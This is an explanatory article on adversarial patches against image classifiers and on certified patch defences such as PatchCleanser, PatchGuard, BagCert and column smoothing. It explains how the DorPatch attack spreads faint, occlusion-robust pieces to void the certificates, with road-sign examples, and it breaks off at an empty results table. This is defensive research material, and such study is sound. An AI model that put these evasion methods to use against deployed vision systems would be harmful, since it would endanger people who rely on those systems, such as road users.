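# Distributed, low-noise adversarial patches and certified patch defences

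## Patch attacks and what a certified defence promises

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial patch changes a limited set of the picture's pixels to make the classifier give a wrong label. For example, a sticker on a stop sign might make the classifier label it a speed limit sign. A certified patch defence is a procedure around a classifier for which researchers can prove, one image at a time, that no patch of a stated kind will succeed. Most of these proofs assume that the patch is one compact piece, so they do not cover a distributed patch, which consists of separate pieces spread too widely for a single small mask to cover. A distributed patch can also be low-noise, meaning that its pixels stay close to the original colours and people hardly notice it.

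### Between a sticker and invisible noise

An evasion attack alters an input to fool a trained model, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, two research groups independently found in 2013 that gradient optimisation produces adversarial images. The attacker computes how the classifier's output responds to each pixel, then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that favours a wrong label. One common limit on the change to each pixel is 8/255 of the full brightness range, and a person who compares the original and altered images will usually see no difference.

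An attacker who can edit the image file can make small changes across the whole image. This method is much less useful to an attacker who can only place a printed object in the scene, because the object fills only part of the camera's view and the attacker cannot change the rest. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) instead left most of the image unchanged and allowed themselves any change within one small region. Their printed patch worked in any scene and could make the classifier output a label of their choice, but anyone looking at the scene could see it.

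A distributed, low-noise patch sits between these two attacks. It changes only a few per cent of the pixels, as a sticker does, while its changes are faint and reach across the whole picture, as noise does. He, Ma and colleagues, in *DorPatch* (2024), whose attack combines the two properties, write a patched image in a form that fits every case:

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ Δ

Here x is the original image. M is a binary mask the size of the image, with a 1 at each pixel the attacker replaces and a 0 everywhere else. Δ is the pattern of new pixel values, and ⊙ multiplies two grids entry by entry.

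The formula allows separate limits on the attack's area, spread and amplitude. The patch budget, which is the share of ones in M, limits area. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of 3% is about 1,500 pixels. A limit on spread restricts where those ones may lie. They fit into a single square 39 pixels wide, but they can also form 30 tiles of 7 by 7 pixels. If the attacker scatters the tiles into all corners, a square mask that covers them all also covers most of the picture. A limit on amplitude restricts how far the pattern may depart from the original, usually in the form ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε. With p = ∞, the bound applies to each pixel separately. With p = 2, it applies to the square root of the summed squared changes, so a few pixels may change a lot if the others change little.

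| Attack | Budget | Spread | Amplitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole-image perturbation | all pixels | everywhere | tiny |
| Compact patch | a few per cent | one region | no limit |
| Sparse attack | a fixed number of pixels | anywhere | no limit |
| Distributed, low-noise patch | a few per cent | separate pieces | small |

An attacker with a distributed, low-noise patch can spread the changed pixels across the image, unlike an attacker with an ordinary sticker, but can change each pixel only by a limited amount. Each attacker can therefore make images that the other cannot, so a proof against one does not carry over to the other. A proof against arbitrary changes to any 1,500 pixels would cover both attackers at that budget, but it is much harder to get.

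Even when a patch is in one piece, its area alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to defend against. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) trained networks to withstand square patches, then computed certificates for other shapes with the same number of pixels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 59.7% of the test images had a certificate against a 25-pixel square, but only 32.4% had one against a 25-pixel line. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the same change of shape made little difference (30.3% for the square and 29.0% for the line).

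### Why researchers turned to proofs

Early patch defences filtered the image. Local Gradient Smoothing damped regions where pixel values jumped sharply, as they tend to inside a patch. Digital Watermarking masked dense clusters of pixels to which the classifier's output was unusually sensitive. Both worked well against attackers who did not account for them.

Chiang and colleagues tested two defences, Local Gradient Smoothing and Digital Watermarking, on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacker could place a patch of 42 by 42 pixels (about 2% of the image) only in the corners. Against an ordinary gradient attack, accuracy was 78% with Local Gradient Smoothing and 56% with Digital Watermarking. When the attacker instead optimised the patch with the filter in place, accuracy fell to 14% and 13% respectively. The smoothing step has usable gradients, so they included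 it in the gradient calculation. Digital Watermarking does not, so they ran the filter as normal but computed the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. With patches of 60 by 60 pixels, also confined to the corners, accuracy fell to 3% and 5%.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier with Digital Watermarking in place did better on naively attacked images (59.3%) than on clean ones (45.3%). The filter always removes something, and on a clean image it removes part of the object.

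The same thing happened outside patch attacks. According to NIST, researchers repeatedly tested defences against weak attackers, and others then broke those defences with stronger attacks. One team got past 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another circumvented 13 defences. Evaluators concluded that they should assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model in full, and an adaptive one, who also knows the defence and designs the attack around it. But a defence that survives one adaptive attack may still fail against another.

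Chiang and colleagues responded with the first certified defence against patches. They fix a patch position and let every pixel inside it take any value from 0 to 1, while every pixel outside keeps its exact value. They then carry these intervals through the network layer by layer, keeping them wide enough to contain every possible value, to get the lowest and highest possible score for each label. If the true label's lowest score is above every other label's highest score, no pattern in that position can change the predicted label. They repeat the calculation for every position and certify the image if it succeeds each time.

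On CIFAR-10 with 5-by-5 patches, the defended network classified 33.9% of clean images correctly, about half the accuracy of an undefended one, and 24.9% of the images had a certificate. That certified share is still higher than the accuracy of the filters against an attacker who knew about them, which was 0.5% for Local Gradient Smoothing and 15.6% for Digital Watermarking.

### What the guarantee covers

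A certificate for an image x is a statement about every image in a set A(x), which contains all the images an attacker could make from x. This set is the threat model, and it must be defined exactly because the proof covers only its members. Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a survey of 17 such defences, attribute the whole difficulty to the requirement that the guarantee hold "for all" these images. Nobody can test every pattern in every position, so the proof must address the set as a whole. The guarantee then holds even against attack methods not yet invented, provided the images they produce are in A(x).

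In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026), A(x) allows one square covering 2.4% of the pixels, anywhere on the image and in any colours. The attacker may know everything about the model and the defence, but may not use two squares or split one into pieces. According to the survey, most defences certify against a single small patch, typically about 2% of the image, although a capable attacker in the physical world might place several. NIST describes a much earlier attack on a road-sign classifier that used separate black and white stickers on the signs. Some defences allow for more than one patch, with drawbacks, but the single square is still the standard case in work from late 2026.

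Certificates also differ in what they guarantee. Under certified recovery, the defended classifier D returns the right label y whatever the attacker does:

D(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x)

Certified detection asks for less. The defence adds an alarm to the classifier f, and the guarantee is that every harmful image sets it off:

if f(x′) ≠ y, then the alarm sounds, for every x′ in A(x)

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) adopt this definition in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*. Other authors require an alarm whenever the patch changes the prediction, which is a different condition if the classifier was already wrong about the clean image. Detection suits a checkpoint where a guard can take over. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) point out in *PatchCleanser* that it suits a driverless car poorly, because an attacker can keep triggering the alarm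 and so stop the system from making any prediction. Their own defence offers recovery by hiding parts of the image in turn and comparing the resulting predictions.

### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the system labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under one particular attack. Certified robust accuracy is the share of labelled, clean test images on which the defence is provably correct against every patch in the threat model. The standard certification test compares predictions with the true label, so it needs labelled images. PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified robust accuracy on ImageNet against a single square patch covering 2% of the pixels. The 62.1% is an estimate of how well the defence will hold up in use, not a guarantee for any individual camera image.

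Nobody can normally compute a model's accuracy under the worst attack in the threat model. Certified accuracy bounds it from below, and robust accuracy under any attack in the threat model bounds it from above. The gap between these bounds can be very large. Saxena and colleagues applied PatchCleanser to a normally trained network on 2,000 images of German traffic signs. Accuracy was 96.1% on clean images and 74.6% under a patch attack, and certified accuracy was 4.8%. Accuracy under the worst attack therefore lies somewhere between 4.8% and 74.6%. A stronger attack might push accuracy below 74.6%, because this one targeted the undefended network and placed its patch at random. But the lack of a certificate for the other 95% of signs doesn't show that an attacker could fool the system on all of them. After the network was retrained on partly masked signs, accuracy was 85.7% under attack and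 60.0% certified, a much narrower gap.

All of these bounds assume one threat model and can fail completely outside it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a defence cuts each picture into ten vertical strips, has a classifier label each strip separately, and returns the label with the most votes. Several of the older defences in the survey use this kind of vote. The threat model is one compact patch, narrow enough to touch at most two strips. Take 100 test pictures on which all ten strips vote correctly. The patch can change at most two votes, which leaves the true label ahead by eight to two, so certified robust accuracy is 100%. Now suppose the attacker cuts the patch into six pieces with the same total area and puts one in each of six strips. If every piece turns its strip to the same wrong label, that label wins by six to four on every picture, and robust accuracy under this attack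 is zero.

The guarantee doesn't cover attacks outside the threat model, but the attacker still has to find a patch that works. A sixth of a patch has less influence than a whole one and may well not change any prediction. Patches that work do exist for real defences. On ImageNet pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, He and colleagues measured 89.1% accuracy for PatchCleanser against a compact patch with a 3% budget, and 10.2% against their distributed patch with the same budget.

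The theorem still holds, because it applies only to patches that one mask can cover and the attacker used a different kind. Such attacks may show only that the threat model was too narrow, in which case a wider one might repair the defence without making it impractical. Or certified robust accuracy, as researchers usually report it, may be a poor guide to how well a system will withstand an attacker who can cut a patch into separate pieces.

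## Theory: why masking certificates need a compact patch

PatchCleanser's proof uses the patch's compactness in only one step, which requires at least one mask in a fixed collection to hide the entire patch. The rest of the proof follows from that and from a check on the clean image. If the patch is in separate pieces, there may be no such mask, and then the proof doesn't apply.

### How PatchCleanser chooses a label

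Xiang and colleagues begin with a list of every region the patch might occupy, for instance every 32-by-32 square in the picture. They then choose a set of masks, each blanking out one rectangle. The set is a covering mask set if, for every region on the list, at least one mask hides the whole region. The defender then knows that at least one mask hides the patch, even without knowing where the patch is.

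The default set has 36 masks, and the algorithm uses them in up to two rounds:

1. Apply each mask to the picture separately and classify the 36 results. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
2. If they don't, call the most common label the majority and every other prediction a disagreer. For each disagreer, leave its mask in place, add each of the 36 masks in turn, and classify the twice-masked pictures. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
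3. If no disagreer passes this test, return the majority label.

On a clean picture a mask seldom changes the label, so the algorithm usually stops after 36 runs of the classifier. On an attacked picture, the mask that hides the patch should restore the true label, while the others may leave the attacker's label in place. The second round tests whether the first mask hid the patch by adding a second mask. If it did, the second mask only covers a little more of a clean picture, and the label should stay the same. If the patch is still visible, one of the second masks will hide it, and the label should change. One of the second masks is the same as the first and changes nothing, so the 36 labels can only agree on the disagreer's own label. In the worst case the two rounds take 1,296 runs.

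### The proof

The proof also needs a property of the clean picture x, whose true label is y. Xiang and colleagues call it two-mask correctness. It holds if the classifier F gives the right label under every pair of masks:

F(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for all masks m₀ and m₁ in the set

A mask here is a grid with a 0 at each hidden pixel and a 1 elsewhere. Two-mask correctness allows both masks to be the same, so it includes correctness under any single mask. With 36 masks, there are 666 different cases to check. By Theorem 1, if the mask set is covering and the classifier has two-mask correctness on x, PatchCleanser returns y for every attacked picture x′ in the threat model.

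Let m\* be a mask that hides the patch. The attacked and clean pictures differ only underneath it, so masking makes them identical:

x′ ⊙ m\* = x ⊙ m\*

Three claims follow from this equation and two-mask correctness:

- Claim 1: at least one first-round prediction is right, namely the one under m\*.
- Claim 2: whatever the first mask is, at least one of its second-round predictions is right, because m\* is among the second masks.
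- Claim 3: if the first mask is m\* itself, all of its second-round predictions are right.

These claims rule out a wrong answer at each step of the algorithm. A wrong answer at step 1 would require 36 wrong predictions, which contradicts Claim 1. A wrong answer at step 2 would require 36 wrong predictions under one first mask, which contradicts Claim 2. A wrong answer at step 3 would require a wrong majority. In that case, the correct prediction under m\* would be a disagreer and would pass its second round by Claim 3, so the algorithm would have stopped at step 2.

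To certify a test picture, the defender runs the 666 checks on the clean version and does not need to simulate an attack. If the classifier mislabels the picture under any pair of masks, the picture is not certified, even if no attacker could exploit the error. Without the true label, the defender can use the checks only to tell whether the predictions agree.

### How large the masks have to be

Mask size is easiest to work out in one dimension. Take a picture n pixels wide and a mask m pixels wide that moves s pixels at a time. A patch that starts just too far right to fit under one mask has to fit under the next. That works for patches up to m − s + 1 pixels wide. For a patch of width p and k mask positions, Xiang and colleagues therefore set

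s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the stride is ⌈193/6⌉ = 33 and the mask is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. The masks start at columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, the last one moved back so that it ends at the picture's edge. A patch that starts at column 32 ends at column 63, just inside the first mask. One that starts at column 33 lies under the second.

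The same positions apply to the rows, which gives 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels. Each hides about 8% of the picture, four times the area of the patch, and two together can hide 16%. The classifier must give the right label under every mask and every pair of masks.

A defender can use smaller masks, but then needs more of them and must run the classifier more times. With only three positions per side, the masks would be 96 pixels wide and hide 18% of the picture. Xiang and colleagues tried different numbers of masks on ImageNet. Their most accurate setting certified 62.2% of pictures and took 672 milliseconds per picture, while a setting chosen for speed certified 44.3% and took 79 milliseconds.

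The theorem requires that some mask hide the patch and leave enough of the picture for the classifier to recognise, so the patch doesn't have to be square. Xiang and colleagues showed that six mask shapes, from a flat strip of 5 by 224 pixels to an upright one of the same size, can cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the pixels. On 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 49.8% against all these rectangles and 68.2% against a 1% square alone.

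*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a more recent defence, tracks only the patch's centre, which makes the role of the patch's width easier to see. A mask of width m hides all of a patch of width p if the centre falls within a stretch of length m − p, so covering every centre on a line of length n takes at least ⌈n / (m − p)⌉ masks. On a 224-pixel line with 64-pixel masks, that is 7 masks for a 32-pixel patch, 14 for a 48-pixel patch and 56 for a 60-pixel patch. (PatchCleanser needs only six for the 32-pixel patch because it uses the fact that the patch can't stick out of the picture.) For a 64-pixel patch, m − p is zero, and no number of masks is enough. If the patch is in pieces, p is the distance from its leftmost changed pixel to its rightmost, however few of the pixels between them are changed.

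CertMask needs only one round of masking. Lyu and colleagues arrange the masks so that every possible patch lies wholly under exactly k of them. When the predictions disagree, the defence returns a label that occurs exactly k times, if there is one. CertMask is much faster than PatchCleanser, and its certified accuracy is up to 13.4 percentage points higher. But it still assumes that the patch is one solid rectangle of known size. If the patch is in two distant pieces, no mask covers all of it.

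### Two pieces in opposite corners

An attacker facing the 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels could change a 7-by-7 square in the top-left corner of the picture and another in the bottom-right. Together the squares have 98 pixels, less than a tenth of the 1,024 in the patch the masks were meant for. One mask hides the top-left square, another hides the bottom-right square, and the other 34 leave both visible.

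Claim 1 fails because no mask m\* exists. Each of the 36 once-masked pictures still contains at least one piece, so the proof no longer gives a reason to expect even one correct prediction in the first round.

Claim 2 fails for 34 of the 36 first masks. It holds for the two corner masks because adding the opposite corner mask removes both pieces, and two-mask correctness then guarantees the correct prediction. With a third piece in another corner, the claim would fail for these two masks as well.

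Claim 3 is still true but useless. It applies only when the first mask hides the whole patch, and none does.

Two-mask correctness is a property of the clean picture, so the attack doesn't affect it, and the clean picture keeps its certificate against one 32-pixel square. If the defender specifies a two-piece patch as the threat model, certification fails at its first step, which checks that the masks cover every possible patch.

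To cover both corners with one rectangular mask, the defender would have to hide the whole picture, and accuracy falls long before masks get that large. Xiang and colleagues kept the number of masks at 36 and increased the patch size. Against a patch 112 pixels wide, which by their formula takes masks of 130 pixels, certified accuracy was 20.5%. Against one 192 pixels wide, clean accuracy was 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. He and colleagues describe a conflict between two assumptions, that the mask is small enough for the classifier to work around it and that it is large enough to hide the whole patch. If the patch is spread widely enough, no single mask can satisfy both. Several masks at once can, but they reduce accuracy and take more computing time.

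### What the attacker still has to achieve

PatchCleanser may well return the right label even without the guarantee. Suppose the two corner pieces make the classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, but only when both are visible. In the first round, the two masks that cover a corner piece produce the prediction "stop", and the other 34 produce "speed limit". The algorithm then keeps the top-left mask in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. If the bottom-right piece has no effect by itself, all 36 predictions are "stop", and PatchCleanser returns that label.

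The attacker can get a wrong label out of the algorithm at any of its three steps, and each makes different demands on the patch:

- At step 1, the same wrong label must appear under all 36 masks, so in the example each piece must also work alone.
- At step 2, a wrong label that is in the minority must survive all 36 second masks.
- At step 3, the wrong label must be the majority, and every disagreer must fail its second round.

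The last of these may be the easiest. In the example, the attacker could succeed at step 3 if the remaining piece changed just one of the 36 second-round labels under each corner mask. A second mask that hides part of the sign might be enough to change one of those labels.

A spread-out patch does not automatically meet these demands. He et al. tested RP2, an earlier attack that makes separate graffiti-like stickers for road signs. It failed against PatchCleanser because the masks disrupted its effect. They therefore optimised their own patch to be occlusion-robust, meaning that it still causes the same wrong label when a mask hides part of it. This patch cut PatchCleanser's accuracy to 10.2%.

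He and colleagues go further and argue that attackers can in practice evade every certified defence that relies on a spatially bounded patch. The theory alone doesn't support this, because it doesn't show whether an attacker can find a patch that works, which may depend on the defence.

### Why amplitude plays no part in the proof

The equation x′ ⊙ m\* = x ⊙ m\* holds whatever colours the attacker chose, because the mask erases them. PatchCleanser's threat model lets every pixel in the patch take any value from 0 to 1. The certificate therefore covers a faint patch in one piece, and the defender would have to run the same 666 checks even if the attacker could make only faint changes.

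Making the patch faint does not restore the guarantee when the patch is in pieces. If every masked picture still contains a changed pixel, even one that is off by a single grey level, no masked picture is identical to its clean version. The proof does not cover pictures that are merely similar. Covering them would require a limit on how much the classifier's output can change when a pixel changes slightly. PatchCleanser works with any classifier because it assumes no such limit.

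Making the patch faint therefore does not weaken the theorem's guarantee, and it gives the attacker somewhat less power over the classifier. It does make people and image filters less likely to detect the patch.

### Defences with small receptive fields

Some older defences limit the influence of a patch inside the network instead of masking the picture. A convolutional network computes a grid of local features, each from a limited area of the picture called its receptive field, and then averages them. In ResNet-50, a standard network, the receptive field is 483 pixels wide, so even a small patch falls within the receptive fields of most features. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a patch covering 3% of the pixels. The share of wrong predictions from individual features rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, and 99.9% of the final predictions were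 wrong.

PatchGuard can use a network called BagNet-17 instead, whose receptive fields are 17 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart. A 224-pixel picture gives 26 by 26 features, or 676. In each direction, a patch of width p can touch at most

w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features, where r is the width of the receptive field and s the distance between neighbouring ones. For a 32-pixel patch this is ⌈48/8⌉ = 6, so all the damage lies within a window of 6 by 6 features.

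For each label, the defence finds the 6-by-6 window with the most evidence for that label, deletes it, and adds up the rest. Suppose the features outside the attacker's window contain evidence t for some wrong label, and the attacker plants evidence e inside the window. If the defence deletes the attacker's window, t is left. If it deletes a different window, that window contained at least e, so at most t is left. This holds even if the two windows overlap, so the attacker can't raise the total above t, however large e is. For the true label, the worst case is that the attacker wipes out all the evidence in one window and the defence then deletes another. If the true label still wins for every position of the attacker's window, the picture has a certificate.

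Suppose the attacker uses two 7-by-7 pieces, too far apart for one window to contain both sets of affected features. Each piece touches at most 3 by 3 features, so together they touch at most 18, half as many as the 32-pixel square can. But the attacker can plant e in both places, and the defence deletes only one, so the other stays in the total. In PatchGuard's default settings the evidence has no upper limit, so the proof no longer limits the wrong label's total. Xiang and colleagues suggest treating several patches as one large region, but note that the region becomes too large when the patches are far apart.

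Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, also use small receptive fields, but their defence, BagCert, turns every local score into a 0 or a 1. No single location can then outweigh the others. Write R(l) for the set of locations that a patch in region l can touch. In the worst case, all of them count against the true label and for a rival. The picture has a certificate if, for every rival label and every possible region l,

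lead of the true label outside R(l) > number of locations in R(l)

A simpler test does not use the locations of the scores. It requires the lead over the whole picture to be more than twice the largest number of locations a patch can touch. On ImageNet, this test certified 18.9% of pictures, compared with 22.9% for the test that uses location.

An example from the PatchGuard paper shows the difference and why it depends on compactness. Eleven local predictions stand in a row, with C for correct and W for wrong: C C W C C W C C W C C. The attacker can change any three neighbouring predictions. The correct label leads 8 to 3, and the simpler test fails because that lead of five is less than twice three. But any three neighbours include one prediction that is already wrong, so the attacker can spoil only two correct ones, and the correct label still wins 6 to 5. An attacker who could change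 any three predictions, neighbouring or not, could spoil three correct ones and win 6 to 5.

BagCert's proof, unlike PatchGuard's, still holds when the patch is in pieces. The region l can be any set of pixels, but the inequality is harder to satisfy when l is scattered because, as Metzen and Yatsura point out, R(l) is small only if l is a small connected region. Their ImageNet model has 56 by 56 locations, 3,136 in all. A 39-by-39 square (a 3% budget) touches at most 196 of them. Thirty separate 7-by-7 pieces have slightly less area but can touch 1,080. The simpler test would then require a lead of more than 2,160, which is possible only if the local scores favour the true label almost everywhere.

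### Column smoothing

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, take a vote among vertical strips, as in the earlier ten-strip example, but with overlapping bands. One band starts at each horizontal position, wrapping around at the edge, and the classifier labels it with the rest of the picture hidden. A picture 224 pixels wide gives 224 views. If the bands are b pixels wide and the patch is p pixels wide, the patch touches p + b − 1 views. In each of these, the attacker may take a vote from the true label and give it to a rival, which reduces the lead by two. The picture therefore has a certificate if the true label leads by more than

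2 × (p + b − 1)

votes. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, improved the method with vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into tiles and can skip the hidden ones. With 19-pixel bands on ImageNet, their ViT-B model certified 38.3% of pictures against a 2% patch and 34.3% against a 3% patch. A PatchGuard model, they note, has 0% certified accuracy against any patch larger than the size it was set up for.

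With 19-pixel bands, a 32-pixel patch touches 50 of the 224 views, so the true label must lead by more than 100 votes. A 7-pixel piece touches 25 views. If the attacker places such pieces 25 columns apart, each touches a different set of views, so nine pieces are enough to touch all 224. Five pieces already make certification impossible, because they touch 125 views and would require a lead of more than 250 when there are only 224 votes. Together, those five pieces cover 245 pixels, less than a quarter of the 32-pixel patch's area.

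Only the horizontal spread matters here. Nine pieces stacked vertically would touch only 25 views, while a single thin horizontal line across the picture would touch all of them. Metzen and Yatsura found the same weakness on CIFAR-10, where the pictures are 32 pixels wide and the bands 4. They tested patches of different shapes, all 24 pixels in area. Patches of 24 by 1 and 12 by 2 pixels reduced column smoothing's certified accuracy to almost zero, while BagCert certified at least 40% of pictures for every shape. The drop follows from the formula, because the 24-pixel-wide patch touches 27 of the 32 views and certification would require a lead of more than 54 votes.

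Levine and Feizi chose connected bands and blocks because they expected a connected patch. They compare these with an earlier defence against sparse attacks, in which the classifier uses a few pixels chosen at random. In their example, the attacker controls a 3-by-3 square in an 8-by-8 picture and the classifier uses four pixels. The chance that at least one of the four belongs to the attacker is 46% if they are chosen at random and 25% if they form a 2-by-2 block. If the attacker instead scatters the nine pixels so that no block contains two of them, the chance for random pixels is still 46%. The chance for a block rises to 56%, because 36 of the 64 possible blocks now contain an attacked pixel.

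The table compares a 3% budget used as one patch with the same budget split into thirty pieces, assuming the attacker places the pieces as well as possible. PatchCleanser's and PatchGuard's masks are set up for the single 39-pixel square.

| Defence | What the patch can affect | One 39 × 39 square | Thirty 7 × 7 pieces | Certificate against the pieces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PatchCleanser | 36 once-masked pictures | at most 35 | all 36 | none |
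| PatchGuard (BagNet-17) | 676 features | 49 | 270 | none |
| BagCert | 3,136 scores | 196 | 1,080 | only with a very large lead |
| Column smoothing (19-pixel bands) | 224 views | 57 | all 224 | none |

These counts include every view the attacker can touch, whether or not its vote changes. A 39-pixel square can fill 17% of a 19-pixel band, but a 7-by-7 piece fills only about 1%. Spreading the patch therefore alters more views but changes each one less. Twelve well-placed single pixels would touch all 224 bands and void the certificate, even though one changed pixel will seldom change a band's vote.

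The vote count also doesn't depend on amplitude, since every touched view counts as lost, however faint the change. Levine and Feizi tested column smoothing on 500 CIFAR-10 images against an attack that made small changes to every pixel. Such an attack affects all the views at once, so column smoothing offers no guarantee against it and might have been especially vulnerable. Its accuracy under the attack was lower than that of an undefended network, but not dramatically.

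## Digital experiments: distributed patches against PatchCleanser

Cutting a patch into pieces removes PatchCleanser's guarantee, but the attacker still has to find pieces that fool the classifier even when masks hide some of them. DorPatch, an attack designed by He and colleagues, searches for such pieces. The researchers tested it mostly on digital images, where every pixel reaches the classifier exactly as the attacker set it. They also removed parts of the method one at a time and found that almost all of its effect on PatchCleanser depended on the part that makes the patch robust to masking.

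### What DorPatch optimises

The attacker has full access to the classifier and can compute gradients through it. For each image, He and colleagues search for a mask M and a pattern Δ that minimise

L_adv + λ₁ L_grp + λ₂ L_den + λ₃ L_str, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

L_adv is low when the classifier gives a wrong label. The other three terms control where the patch lies and what it looks like, and each λ sets the weight of one term.

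L_grp, the group-sparsity term, limits the patch to a small number of solid tiles. Each tile is 7 by 7 pixels and belongs to the patch either entirely or not at all, so that an attacker can cut the pieces out of a printed sheet. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 1,024 tiles, and a 3% budget is enough for 30 of them. The term adds up one number per tile:

L_grp = Σₗ ‖M ⊙ Gₗ‖₂

where Gₗ is a grid with a 1 at each pixel of tile l and a 0 elsewhere. During the search the mask values may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If all 49 pixels of a tile have the value t, the tile costs 7t, so lowering t by 0.01 saves the same amount whether the tile is nearly opaque or nearly transparent. A tile that contributes little to the attack therefore shrinks all the way to zero. If the cost were 49t² instead, the saving would fade as t fell, and many faint tiles would remain.

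The density term, L_den, spreads the tiles out. He and colleagues divide the image into 64 equal regions, count the patch pixels in each, and take the standard deviation of the counts. Thirty tiles in 30 different regions give a standard deviation of about 24 pixels, compared with about 128 when the same tiles are packed into two regions.

Image dropout makes the patch robust to occlusion. It has no term in the formula, but it changes the pictures used to compute L_adv. At each step of the search, He and colleagues make 128 copies of the patched picture, blank out random squares in them, and adjust the patch so that it works on all the copies together. A patch that depends on any one tile does badly, because some of the copies lack that tile. Xiang and colleagues similarly trained PatchCleanser's classifier with cutout, which blanks out random squares in the training pictures so that the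 classifier learns to recognise partly hidden objects.

L_str, the structural loss, makes the changes look like something that belongs in a photograph. For each pixel i of the patched picture, with brightness xᵢ and neighbours N(i), it adds

(1/Vᵢ) × Σⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)² × minⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², for j in N(i)

The sum is large if the pixel differs from its neighbours overall, and the minimum is large only if the pixel differs from all of them. Suppose each pixel has four neighbours. A lone speck that differs by 0.2 from all four adds 0.16 × 0.04, or 0.0064, to the loss before the division by Vᵢ. A pixel on an edge might differ by 0.2 from two neighbours and by 0.01 from the other two, and it adds about 800 times less. The loss therefore penalises isolated specks much more than edges. Vᵢ is the variance of the original picture around the pixel, so changes are penalised less in busy areas such as foliage,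 where people are less likely to notice them.

The bound ε keeps the patch faint, and He and colleagues use the version with p = 2. The structural loss alone would not be enough, because a large, smooth area of the wrong colour would add little to that loss.

### Why the mask comes before the pixel values

Gradients can guide small colour changes but not the choice of tiles, because a tile is either in the patch or not. There are also more than 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 tiles out of 1,024, too many to try. He and colleagues therefore allow tiles to be partly transparent in the first stage of the search. A tile with a mask value of 0.3 shows 30% of the pattern and 70% of the original picture, and the attacker can adjust that value gradually along with the colours.

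At the end of this stage, they rank the tiles by opacity and keep the most opaque ones until the budget runs out. They make these tiles fully opaque and remove the others. The colours no longer suit the patch, because they were optimised for half-transparent tiles and for a patch that still included the discarded ones. A second stage therefore keeps the mask fixed and optimises the colours again. The group-sparsity and density terms depend only on the mask, so they drop out, leaving L_adv, the structural loss and the amplitude bound.

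Ranking the tiles by opacity is a shortcut, since two tiles of middling opacity might work better together than the higher-ranked tiles. An earlier attack, SAPF, makes the choice more rigorously. It replaces the yes-or-no mask with continuous variables under extra constraints, and alternates between optimising positions and colours. He et al. tried that solver on DorPatch's objective with a 12% budget. PatchCleanser's accuracy was 2.5% against the resulting patches and 1.0% against those from the two-stage method. The low accuracy therefore doesn't depend on the shortcut, although the two-stage method produced many more false certificates.

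### Why an untargeted attack settles on one wrong label

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong label. The same patch may produce different wrong labels under 36 different masks, so that a stop sign is classified as a speed limit sign under some masks and a yield sign under others. He et al. argue that such a patch is unlikely to evade PatchCleanser, which bases its decision on whether predictions agree.

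The wrong labels must agree to produce a false certificate, because the certification test requires the same label under every pair of masks. The argument is too strong for a wrong answer alone, because PatchCleanser always returns one of its 36 first-round labels. If all 36 are wrong, the answer is wrong even if the labels differ.

When some masks restore the true label, agreement among the wrong labels helps the attacker. Suppose the true label, "stop", appears under 12 of the 36 masks and three wrong labels appear under eight masks each. "Stop" is then the most common label, and PatchCleanser returns it unless one of the wrong labels passes a second round. If the other 24 masks all produced "speed limit" instead, that would be the majority label. PatchCleanser would then return "stop" only if one of the 12 masks that produced it still did so under all 36 second masks.

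He and colleagues therefore begin with an untargeted search, which finds the wrong labels that are easiest to reach. They then choose the most common label among the masked copies and optimise for it through the rest of both stages. This gives the attack the consistency of a targeted one without forcing the picture into a label that may be hard to reach.

### Accuracy under attack

He and colleagues used the ResNet classifiers that PatchCleanser's developers had released for ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). They report averages over 1,000 test images per dataset, all of which the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. They tested patch budgets of 3%, 6% and 12% of the picture, and set PatchCleanser up to protect against a single square of each of these sizes.

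The experiments compared DorPatch with four earlier attacks. LaVAN puts a compact patch at a random position and optimises only its colours. LOAP, from *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020), also looks for the best position in each image. IAP uses a generative network to make a compact patch that blends in with its surroundings. RP2 first looks for a sparse change to the whole image, which shows where the classifier is most vulnerable, and then optimises separate stickers at those places. For this comparison, the stickers were at least 7 by 7 pixels, the same size as DorPatch's tiles. RP2 was the only other distributed attack, and it has no counterpart to DorPatch's image dropout.

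The table gives robust accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent. Each range covers PatchCleanser's three settings.

| Attack | No defence, 3% budget | PatchCleanser, 3% budget | PatchCleanser, 6% budget | PatchCleanser, 12% budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
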